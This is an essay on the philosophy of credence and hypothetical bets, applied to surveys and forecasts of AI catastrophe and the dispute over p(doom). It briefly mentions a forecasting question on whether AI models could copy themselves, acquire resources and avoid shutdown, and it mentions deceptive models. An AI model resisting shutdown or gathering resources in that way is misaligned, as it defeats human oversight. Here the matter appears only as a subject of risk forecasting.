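Hájek holds that a counterfactual is true only if, shortly before the time it is about, the chance of the consequent given the antecedent was 1. He accepts that this makes most of the counterfactuals people utter false. For example, it is false that a cup would have fallen if someone had let go of it, because there was a tiny chance that a gust of wind would hold it up. Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, notes that few philosophers accept this kind of scepticism, although the argument for it is simple and powerful. Schwarz, in *Paper on unspecific antecedents*, argues that Hájek's account can't explain how we understand unspecific antecedents, and suggests an explanation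 that may somewhat weaken the case for scepticism.

Hájek softens his view by allowing that a counterfactual can be approximately true if the relevant chance is close to 1. This would be enough for bets on rain, since if a machine offered Ann a ticket at random, the chance that she would name a price within a cent or two of 30 cents might be very high. But he also thinks a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent was a live possibility at the relevant time. As far as anyone knows, an outside bookmaker has never had any chance of turning up, so we have no chance to assign to Ann's naming 20 cents if he did.

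### If payment is impossible

So far we have assumed that somebody could pay Ann, but suppose she must collect the prize as a living human being after every human being has died. No possible world contains such a payment. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, because no world has the antecedent true and the consequent false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, compares this to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which is true because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

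It is then true that Ann would bet at 0.20 if someone offered her this bet, and also true that she would bet at 0.90. By the betting definition, she and everyone else have every credence from 0 to 1.

Williamson defends the standard account as follows. Suppose that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its antecedent true, and which of those also make its consequent true. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets of worlds are empty, whatever the consequent is. Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are therefore either all true or all false. But "if Ann collected after extinction, she would collect after extinction" is surely true, so they are all true.

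Mathematicians also rely on opposite counterfactuals both being true. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose there were one, *p*, and multiply all the whole numbers up to *p*. Adding one to the product would give a prime number, because no prime up to *p* would divide it. That number would also not be prime, because it would be larger than the largest prime.

Opponents of the standard account point to conditionals that it counts as true but that seem plainly false. Daniel Nolan's example is about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, a construction now known to be impossible. On the standard account, if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds to the theory. In the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the children are still too far away and too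 ill to care.

This is also the best reply on behalf of the betting definition. Perhaps in the closest impossible world where Ann collects after extinction, everything else is the same as in the actual world, including her credence of 0.20. She would then bet at 0.20, not 0.90.

But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals*, it is an open question what makes one impossible world closer than another. The laws of logic can fail in such worlds, so in some of them Ann presumably has a credence of 0.20 and rationally bets at 0.90. We would place these worlds further away because we think her price should match her credence, but the definition was supposed to establish that. Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak suggest instead that when a counterfactual of this kind is informative, we reinterpret its antecedent as something possible. In Ann's case, we would have to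 reinterpret "collects after extinction" as some possible payment, and there would again be several to choose from.

Williamson explains Nolan's example by a rule of thumb. When we accept one of two opposite counterfactuals, we automatically reject the other. The rule is reliable when the antecedent is possible, so we rarely notice that it can fail. If he is right, our confidence that Ann would not bet at 0.90 may come from the same rule.

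### Sardines in the neighbour's cupboard

Bets can lack a single price even when payment is easy. Mahtani (2018), in *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, contrasts two propositions. The first is that a fair coin will land heads on its next toss. Ann would say 50 cents in every close world where someone put her through de Finetti's test. The second is that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her cupboard. Ann may be determined not to name a price below 10 cents or above 80, but she has to choose on a whim within those limits. She says 0.356 in one close world and 0.357 in another, with the same evidence and no lapse in her reasoning, so there is no single number she would name.

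Many philosophers respond to such examples by allowing imprecise credences. They usually represent Ann by a set of credence functions, each of which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every proposition she can consider. Between them, the functions assign every number from 0.1 to 0.8 to the proposition about the sardines. Mahtani objects that the individual functions don't correspond to anything in particular about Ann. Her choices in various situations determine the set, but the theory doesn't usually explain how.

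Mahtani builds the representation directly from those choices. It covers all the closest worlds in which someone puts Ann through one or more of de Finetti's tests. Each of these worlds gives a set containing every credence function that fits the numbers Ann names there. Together these sets make up what Mahtani calls a mega-set, which represents Ann's state of belief.

A small example has only three scenarios. In each of them Ann faces one test:

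| Scenario | Proposition | Number she names | Functions in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sardines | 0.4 | All that give sardines 0.4 |
| 2 | Sardines | 0.6 | All that give sardines 0.6 |
| 3 | Heads | 0.5 | All that give heads 0.5 |

Each set is large, because an answer about sardines leaves open what number a function gives to heads, and an answer about heads leaves open the number for sardines. On Mahtani's rule, we can say something about Ann's credence if it is true of at least one function in every set. We can say that her credence in sardines is below 0.9, because the functions in scenario 1 give it 0.4, those in scenario 2 give it 0.6, and some of those in scenario 3 give it a number below 0.9. We can't say that it is below 0.5, because every function in scenario 2 gives it 0.6. We can say that her credence in heads is 0.5, because every set contains functions that give heads 0.5.

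Ann is rational if her answers within each scenario fit the laws of probability. They don't have to agree between scenarios, so she can rationally say 0.4 in one and 0.6 in another. But suppose that in a fourth scenario she prices sardines at 0.4 and no sardines at 0.5. A customer can buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she will have to pay out $1 whatever is in the cupboard.

Mahtani's account also avoids a puzzle that Roger White raised. Ann has no evidence about some claim, P, so her credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. He writes whichever of "P" and "not P" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and Ann sees it land with "P" facing up. She now knows that P is true if and only if the coin landed heads. On the usual view, every credence function in the set that represents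 her must then give P and heads the same probability. So either her credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range, or her credence in P shrinks to 0.5, though she seems to have learned nothing useful about either.

On Mahtani's account, neither has to change. Ann always says 0.5 when asked about heads, and she may say anything between 0 and 1 when asked about P alone. When asked about both together, she says 0.5 for both, because otherwise a customer could exploit her. So whether Ann has a single price for a bet on P can depend on which other bets she has to price at the same time. To represent this, Mahtani has to let the sets include functions that break the laws of probability, which she admits is controversial.

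### Three sources of spread

A person's answers to a hypothetical bet might vary for at least three reasons. We may not have specified how the payment works, she may have to pick a number arbitrarily, or her belief may be imprecise.

We can separate these by comparing Ann, whose credence in extinction is exactly 0.20, with Eva, whose credence is imprecise and ranges from 0.10 to 0.40. Suppose they both think that 60 percent of the risk comes from disasters that would spare the elephants, and that they share the same views about bookmakers and protectors. The same calculations as before give these prices for a $1 ticket:

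| | Prize goes to the elephants | Bookmaker pays in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 13 cents | 11 cents |
| Eva | 6 to 29 cents | 6 to 21 cents |

Ann's price varies only between the stories, so the variation disappears once we say how the payment works. It reflects our unspecific question and her opinions on elephants and bookmakers, but it doesn't make her credence in extinction any less exact. Eva's price also varies within each story, and no further detail about the payment would remove that variation.

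Mahtani treats arbitrary choice as characteristic of the cases that lead philosophers to imprecise credences. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose that a machine lets Ann price a rain ticket only at 25 or 35 cents. Her credence in rain is exactly 0.3, so either price exposes her to an expected loss of 5 cents, and she picks one on a whim. Her answers vary across close worlds although her belief is precise. (Mahtani's own test allows any number, which avoids this case.)

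Conversely, Eva may habitually name the middle of any range that seems reasonable to her. She then prices the sardine ticket at 45 cents in every close world, just like someone whose credence is exactly 0.45. But someone with that credence would prefer the sardine ticket to a raffle ticket with a 40 percent chance of the same prize, and would prefer a raffle ticket with a 50 percent chance to the sardine ticket. Eva may have no settled preference in either case. Mahtani could count these choices too, because the account can be extended beyond bets, for instance to whether a man walks or runs for his train.

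Of the three, only imprecise belief is a fact about how likely a person thinks the event is. An arbitrary choice is something she does when she must answer, and it is good evidence of imprecise belief if we have ruled out explanations like the machine's limited prices. Some theorists look instead for a gap between the prices at which a person would buy and sell, which can have other causes too. Ann had such a gap when she suspected that her neighbour had seen the rain radar, even though her credence in rain was exactly 0.3 before he came.

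### Which payments leave the bettor as she was

Mahtani counts only scenarios in which the bettor has the same relevant evidence and preferences as she actually has, and reasons equally well. This excludes the neighbour's offer and so avoids the interference problem that Rabinowicz and Eriksson raised. Many scenarios remain for a bet on rain, such as those with the random machine.

For a bet on extinction, the condition excludes most of the stories about payment, because they give the bettor new evidence or, if she doesn't care about elephants, new preferences. The pump meets the condition for Ann, but her price is then 13 cents, so keeping her evidence and preferences the same is not enough. The prize must also keep its value if humanity dies out. Mahtani can assume that the prize keeps its value in the sardine example, but not in a bet on extinction.

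If we exclude the pump as well, we may have no scenarios left that test Ann on extinction. The sets from her other tests don't limit what number a function gives to extinction, so every set contains a function that gives it 0.2 and another that gives it 0.9. Mahtani's rule then lets us say that her credence in extinction is 0.2, and also lets us say that it is 0.9. This is much like the result for impossible antecedents. Mahtani notices that odd results can arise when no scenario tests certain propositions together, and suggests that we could assume there is a relevant scenario for every combination of propositions a person can consider. But we can't assume that for extinction.

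### Letting context choose

A defender may reply that we never state all of a counterfactual's assumptions, and that context supplies the rest. Quine's example is about Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. It seems right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing how ruthless he was, and catapults if we are discussing the weapons he knew. Similarly, when we ask about Ann's bets to learn her credence, perhaps the context restricts us to worlds in which her opinion about extinction is unchanged and the prize keeps its value.

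This view has some merit, since we understood which price would have been right in each story and didn't think that Ann's love of elephants was part of the answer. Most philosophers also agree that context plays some role in counterfactuals. But it is hard to say how context selects the facts to hold fixed, as Nelson Goodman saw in 1947. When we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we hold fixed that it was dry but not that it stayed unlit. The obvious explanation, that it would still have been dry if someone had struck it, relies on another counterfactual of the kind we wanted to explain.

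Hájek compares the appeal to context to Harry Potter's magic wand. If a theorist says exactly how context selects the worlds, Hájek expects to find counterexamples, and if she doesn't, her theory makes no predictions. He contrasts counterfactuals with a remark like "all the beer is in the fridge". A host who says this at a party doesn't mean all the beer in the world, and he can explain to a confused guest that he meant the beer he bought that afternoon. Hájek doubts that anyone could give such a paraphrase of "if I were to jump, I would come down", because endlessly many things might go wrong.

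For a bet on rain, we can give a partial paraphrase by describing a random machine and a small stake. For a bet on extinction, the paraphrase would have to be something like "the worlds in which Ann can be paid and still thinks extinction as likely as she does now". This could help two people who already know what a credence is avoid a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't help someone relying on the bet to learn what a credence is.

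Suppose we adopt the paraphrase anyway, and also require the prize to keep its full value. Ann then bets at 0.20 in all the relevant worlds, however the payment works, so "she would bet at 0.20" is true on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts. Eva still names prices anywhere from 10 to 40 cents, because holding an imprecise belief fixed doesn't make it precise. The stipulation removes only the variation that came from the stories. But it is as circular as the earlier attempts to hold Ann's belief fixed, because if we had mistakenly put in 0.35 for her, the hypothetical bet would have given us 0.35.

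## What hypothetical bets say about probabilities of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that he put the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. People in the industry call such a number their p(doom). Shendruk (2026) calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. If hypothetical bets could define a credence in extinction, we could use them to explain what he meant by his number.

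*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI that range from under 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people mean different things by "doom", such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. This matters for the betting interpretation, because a bettor could collect after some of these events but not after human extinction.

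### Which catastrophes leave someone to collect

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct in the strict sense, but forecasters sometimes use a looser definition. Hadshar reports that a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Those people could in principle settle a bet. But if 4,000 out of 8 billion survived and Ann's chances were the same as everyone else's, she would have one chance in two million of being among them. Even then her winnings would buy her very little, so her betting rate would be practically 0 whatever her credence.

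The institute also asks about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of people within five years. Suppose Ann's credence in such a catastrophe is 0.05, and she cares about money only if she survives. If she expects it to kill a fifth of humanity and make a dollar worth 1.5 times as much to the survivors, then *k*, the value of a dollar to her after the event relative to its usual value, is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. By the earlier formula for betting rates, she would pay 5.9 cents for a $1 ticket, which is close to her credence. If she expects it to kill 99 percent of people and double the value of a dollar to the survivors, *k* is 0.02 and she would pay a tenth of a cent.

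A bet on loss of control seems hard to settle, even though everyone might survive to collect. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Nobody could ever establish that the loss was irreversible, because at any given date people might still regain control later. Ann could bet instead that humans won't be in control in 2100. She and her opponent would then have to agree on what control is, and payment would depend on whether whatever runs the banks by then honours their contract.

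| Event | Who could collect? | What would the prize be worth? | What does the bettor have to imagine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with nobody left | Nobody | Nothing | A payment, and a life in which to spend it |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | A few thousand people | Very little | Almost as much as for extinction |
| More than 10 percent dead | Most people or very few, depending on the death toll | Anything from more than usual to almost nothing | Little, if the toll is near 10 percent |
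| Loss of control with survivors | Anyone still alive | It depends on whether people keep their property | A referee who can tell that control is gone for good |

### Recent answers

The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

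Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. Forecasters answered for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and for a world of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these probabilities for the median expert:

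| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In terms of bets, each number is the price of a ticket that the seller refunds if the scenario doesn't come about. Someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe by 2100 also needs a credence in each scenario. If Ann agreed with the median expert and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, her credence in a catastrophe by 2100 would be 6 percent.

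Other recent surveys combine extinction with disempowerment. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of 59 answers was 25 percent. The middle half ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and all answers fell between 5 and 95 percent. Attendees interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on it.

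Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development continued unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer afterwards was 70 percent. People who attend such a talk, or a summit on existential risk, are not a random sample.

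In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4 percent for the next 100 years and calls it extinction risk, without mentioning disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, mentions another round in 2024 whose results had not yet appeared.

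Some polls ask for words instead of numbers, and no particular betting rate corresponds to an answer like "somewhat likely". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles asks what this belief does to the people who hold it and go on using chatbots. Their continued use is weak evidence that they don't believe what they told the pollster, because one person who gives up chatbots does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

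In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Seven people answered exactly 0, and the middle 90 percent of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their records so far give us little reason to prefer either group's estimate for extinction.

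### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

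The two medians for AI, 2 percent and 1 in 30 million, differ by a factor of 600,000. Someone who could collect on a bet that extinction will happen would pay 2 cents for a ticket with a $1 prize if her credence were 2 percent. If it were 1 in 30 million, she would pay 2 cents only if the prize were $600,000.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People who think that extinction is possible but very unlikely may pick a number that looks small. One percent looks small on a scale from 0 to 100 but large next to the risk of being killed by lightning. Researchers could separate the two effects by writing the same examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after giving only common events as examples.

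One of the institute's staff suggested that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller could matter a great deal, since a 600-fold change would turn the experts' 3 percent into 1 in 20,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

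A single summary statistic can hide a lot about survey answers. In an older Rethink Priorities survey of the American public, the most common answer for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent.

### Paying forecasters before the event

Since money is worthless after extinction, researchers have looked for ways to reward forecasters earlier. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose methods for questions where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. One of them, reciprocal scoring, rewards a forecaster for predicting other forecasters' answers, so the organisers can pay her as soon as those answers are in. If she thinks the others are trying hard to get the right answer and knows nothing else about their views, she does best to work out the right answer herself.

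The method does not measure her credence if she knows that the others disagree with her. If her credence in extinction is 0.10 but she expects superforecasters to answer 0.004, she should report 0.004. She might report 0.10 if she thought that everyone else would see what she saw, but she could be wrong about that. In the 2022 tournament, people who were strongly convinced of the risk from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

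The institute once reported a prediction about other people's answers as a credence. In an early wave of LEAP, it asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) best matched reality. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose rapid progress. The institute first described this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. One of them pointed out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be far more than 55 percent sure that the candidate will win.

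Forecasters can also bet on early warning signs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in 2023. The worried group initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. After participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, the groups' estimates were 20 and 0.12 percent. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Karger says that they expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the original gap.

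One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1 percent likely, but said it would raise their credence in catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. For a sceptic with exactly these credences, the credence without the warning sign has to be about 0.09 percent:

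0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

A bet that pays in 2030 could test the 0.01 credence in the warning sign, but not the 1 percent or the 0.09 percent, because these are credences in the catastrophe given that the sign does or doesn't appear. A bet on a warning sign therefore reveals a bettor's credence in extinction only if we already know how likely they think extinction is with the sign and without it.

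The same limitation applies to attempts to find better warning signs. In another project, researchers interviewed experts and superforecasters to write 75 new questions. They calculated how informative the questions were from what eight superforecasters said they would believe about extinction from AI after each answer. By this measure, the questions with answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites.

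### Drawing from an urn

Another method compares the catastrophe with a draw from an urn. Ann chooses between two tickets that each pay $100. One pays if the catastrophe happens by a certain date, and the other pays if somebody draws a red ball on that date from an urn of 100 balls. An experimenter changes the number of red balls until Ann is equally happy with either ticket. If she is equally happy when there are 10 red balls, her credence in the catastrophe is 0.10.

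Unlike asking for a price, this method works even if Ann dislikes risk or values her second dollar less than her first, because both tickets have the same prize. She does have to believe that the draw is fair and has nothing to do with the catastrophe, and the $100 must be worth the same to her whether or not the catastrophe happens.

For extinction, this last assumption is false. Both tickets are worthless if humanity dies out, and only the urn ticket can pay if it survives, so Ann will prefer the urn ticket even if just one ball in a million is red. In general, she is indifferent when the proportion of red balls equals her betting rate, so the urn corrects for her attitude to risk but not for what a prize is worth after the event.

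We could leave out the prizes and just ask her which is more likely, extinction or drawing a red ball. This may help her settle on a probability, but we would have to take her word for it.

Making survival the prize works better, because nobody has to pay Ann after extinction and the value of money is irrelevant. Imagine she can remove one of two dangers. One is that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. The other is a machine that will draw a ball from the urn and destroy humanity if it is red. If she removes the danger from AI, humanity still faces the urn, and vice versa. Suppose she thinks the two extinctions would be equally bad, and survival equally good either way. She should then remove the danger from AI if her credence that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 exceeds the proportion of red balls. If her credence is 0.10, she is indifferent when 10 balls in 100 are red.

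This avoids the worthless prize, but the offer may still change her belief. If someone could remove the danger from AI, he would probably do it whatever Ann chose, so learning of his offer should make her think extinction is less likely. Survival may also be less good if he removes that danger, because the only way to do so might be to give up AI and its benefits. Still, governments and charities face small versions of this choice when they divide money between AI safety and, say, preventing pandemics. Their decisions depend on how much each dollar would reduce each risk as well as on how large the risks are.

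### The dispute over p(doom)

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues against p(doom). It begins with John Graunt, who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the records, but the essay argues that no outcome would show a p(doom) of 30 percent to be wrong. Superforecasters earn trust by making hundreds of forecasts that people can check, but a good record on elections is little evidence that they can forecast an unprecedented event. A p(doom) also depends on whether we classify extinction by AI as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or something else.

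The essay accepts that a p(doom) can be a coherent report of someone's confidence, but objects that the number provides no information about the world and that people still use it to direct large amounts of money. It would prefer researchers to test specific claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. Shendruk makes a similar objection and adds that an average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

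The argument about falsification would also rule out ordinary weather forecasts, since neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes a 30 percent forecast of rain. And some outcomes do count against a p(doom). Suppose Ben's credence in extinction by 2036 is 0.95 and Ann's is 0.10. Survival until then is 18 times as likely on Ann's credence as on Ben's (0.90 against 0.05), and if it happens, people will be there to observe it. Extinction would favour Ben, but nobody could observe it, so the test can only favour Ann.

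The critics make a better case that p(doom) estimates are poorly supported than that they have no definite meaning. The essay compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 percent. We should distrust those cardiologists because we understand their estimates and can see that most of them must be badly wrong. To show that a p(doom) has no definite meaning, a critic has to show that the speaker has no definite degree of belief. The experiment with percentages and odds is better evidence for this than the disagreement among experts.

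The betting interpretation can give meaning to the probability of an event with no earlier cases. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* gives the example of whether someone will set foot on Mars by 2030. People who think that probabilities are frequencies have no good answer, because there are no earlier cases to count. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can make a guess and accept bets at matching odds. "10 percent" then means the same for Mars as for rain, and it differs from 20 percent in the odds the Bayesian would accept. If betting also worked for extinction, a p(doom) would have a clear meaning, although the lack of earlier cases would still make it hard to justify.

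But somebody can pay out a bet about Mars. The price of a bet on extinction depends on how we imagine the payment, unless we fix the person's credence in advance.

A more modest view is that these numbers have partial content. They may express a range or a comparison with other risks, and they get this content from ordinary choices rather than an imaginary bet. For example, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk. But he asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years and he wasn't making a big effort to prevent it. Believing that would change his life, while believing in a one-in-a-million chance presumably wouldn't, but it is hard to think of anything he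 would do at 30 percent and not at 27.

Karger defends stated numbers on similar grounds. He argues that people who make policy on these risks already rely on forecasts but rarely state them, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. The numbers from the 2023 project showed that much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing, which their general attitudes might have hidden. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

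Others defend p(doom) by comparing it to the risk that a company will go bankrupt. No company goes bankrupt often enough to give us a frequency, yet investors combine their guesses about that risk into an exact share price. The critics have a good answer, which is that investors, unlike people who estimate p(doom), lose money when they guess badly.

*Not Even Wrong* also argues that if a p(doom) is only a rough heuristic, we should stop using it to calculate expected values, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet higher standards. But a rough estimate is good enough for a calculation if every number in its range leads to the same decision. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is between 10 and 40 percent, like Eva's imprecise credence, the measure would save between about 80 million and 330 million of the people now alive, in expectation.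 It is probably worth a great deal of money either way. The college graduates' answers are too far apart to lead to the same decision. The measure would save about 16 million people in expectation if the risk is 2 percent, but only about 27 people if the risk is 1 in 30 million.

### "I put AI extinction at 10 percent"

Suppose Farid, an AI researcher, says this over dinner. If we interpret his statement as a hypothetical bet, we can settle a few things about it:

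- He is reporting how confident he is, and doesn't mean that one in ten civilisations like ours has died out.
- He is giving a rate for both sides of a bet. The Anthropic researcher's "more than 10 percent" tells us that he would pay at least 10 cents for a $1 ticket, but not the price at which he would sell one.
- His numbers have to fit together. Suppose he puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the same date at only 5 percent. A customer could sell him a $1 ticket on extinction for 10 cents and buy one on mass death from him for 5. Extinction would also count as mass death, so he could never win on the first ticket without paying out on the second, and he would lose at least 5 cents whatever happened.

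The bet leaves other things open:

- **The date.** A bet has to have one, but Farid may not have one in mind. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 percent, which came without a date. Dates also get lost in retelling. Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" and a few lines later writes "by 2030".
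- **The conditions.** Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Farid may have a similar condition in mind, or he may have allowed for the chance of regulation already.
- **The payment.** If the prize went to Ann's elephants and Farid agreed with her that 40 percent of the risk would kill them too, he would pay only 6 cents.
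- **The precision.** Farid may mean exactly 10 percent, or anything from 3 to 30.
- **The evidence.** Even if we knew exactly what he would pay, we wouldn't know whether he had any good reason for it.

He could settle the first two by saying more, without a bookmaker. The precision is harder to settle because he may not know it himself. If he said 10 percent at dinner and 1 in 50,000 the next morning, after reading about lightning, one of the questions might have measured a definite belief badly, or he might have had no definite belief to measure.

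Unstable answers alone can't tell us which. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight every time doesn't prove that the person on it has no weight, but we know that people have weights because better scales agree with each other. We have no better instrument for measuring beliefs about extinction. We can, however, show Farid both of his answers. If he immediately says the second was a slip and can explain why, using the same reasons he gives for his other opinions about AI, he probably had a belief near 10 percent all along. If he can rule out 1 in 50,000 but can't choose between 5 and 20 percent, his belief is imprecise, and "10 percent" was a convenient number from that range. If both answers still seem fine to him and he would make the same choices on either, his number meant hardly anything.

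The college graduates' answers probably include all three cases. A 600,000-fold shift is too large for us to treat the 2 percent as a slightly inaccurate measure of what a typical respondent believed. But their answers weren't random. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes when they used percentages, and 50 percent when they used odds. Perhaps many of them had an opinion about AI's share of the total risk but not about how large that risk was. This is tentative, because group medians can hide what individuals did, and anyone paying attention will rate extinction by AI no more likely than extinction from all causes.

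Experts who have thought about the question for years are more likely to have a belief that stays the same, to within a factor of ten or so, when the format of the question changes. Researchers could test this by asking them both versions some weeks apart and having them explain any difference.
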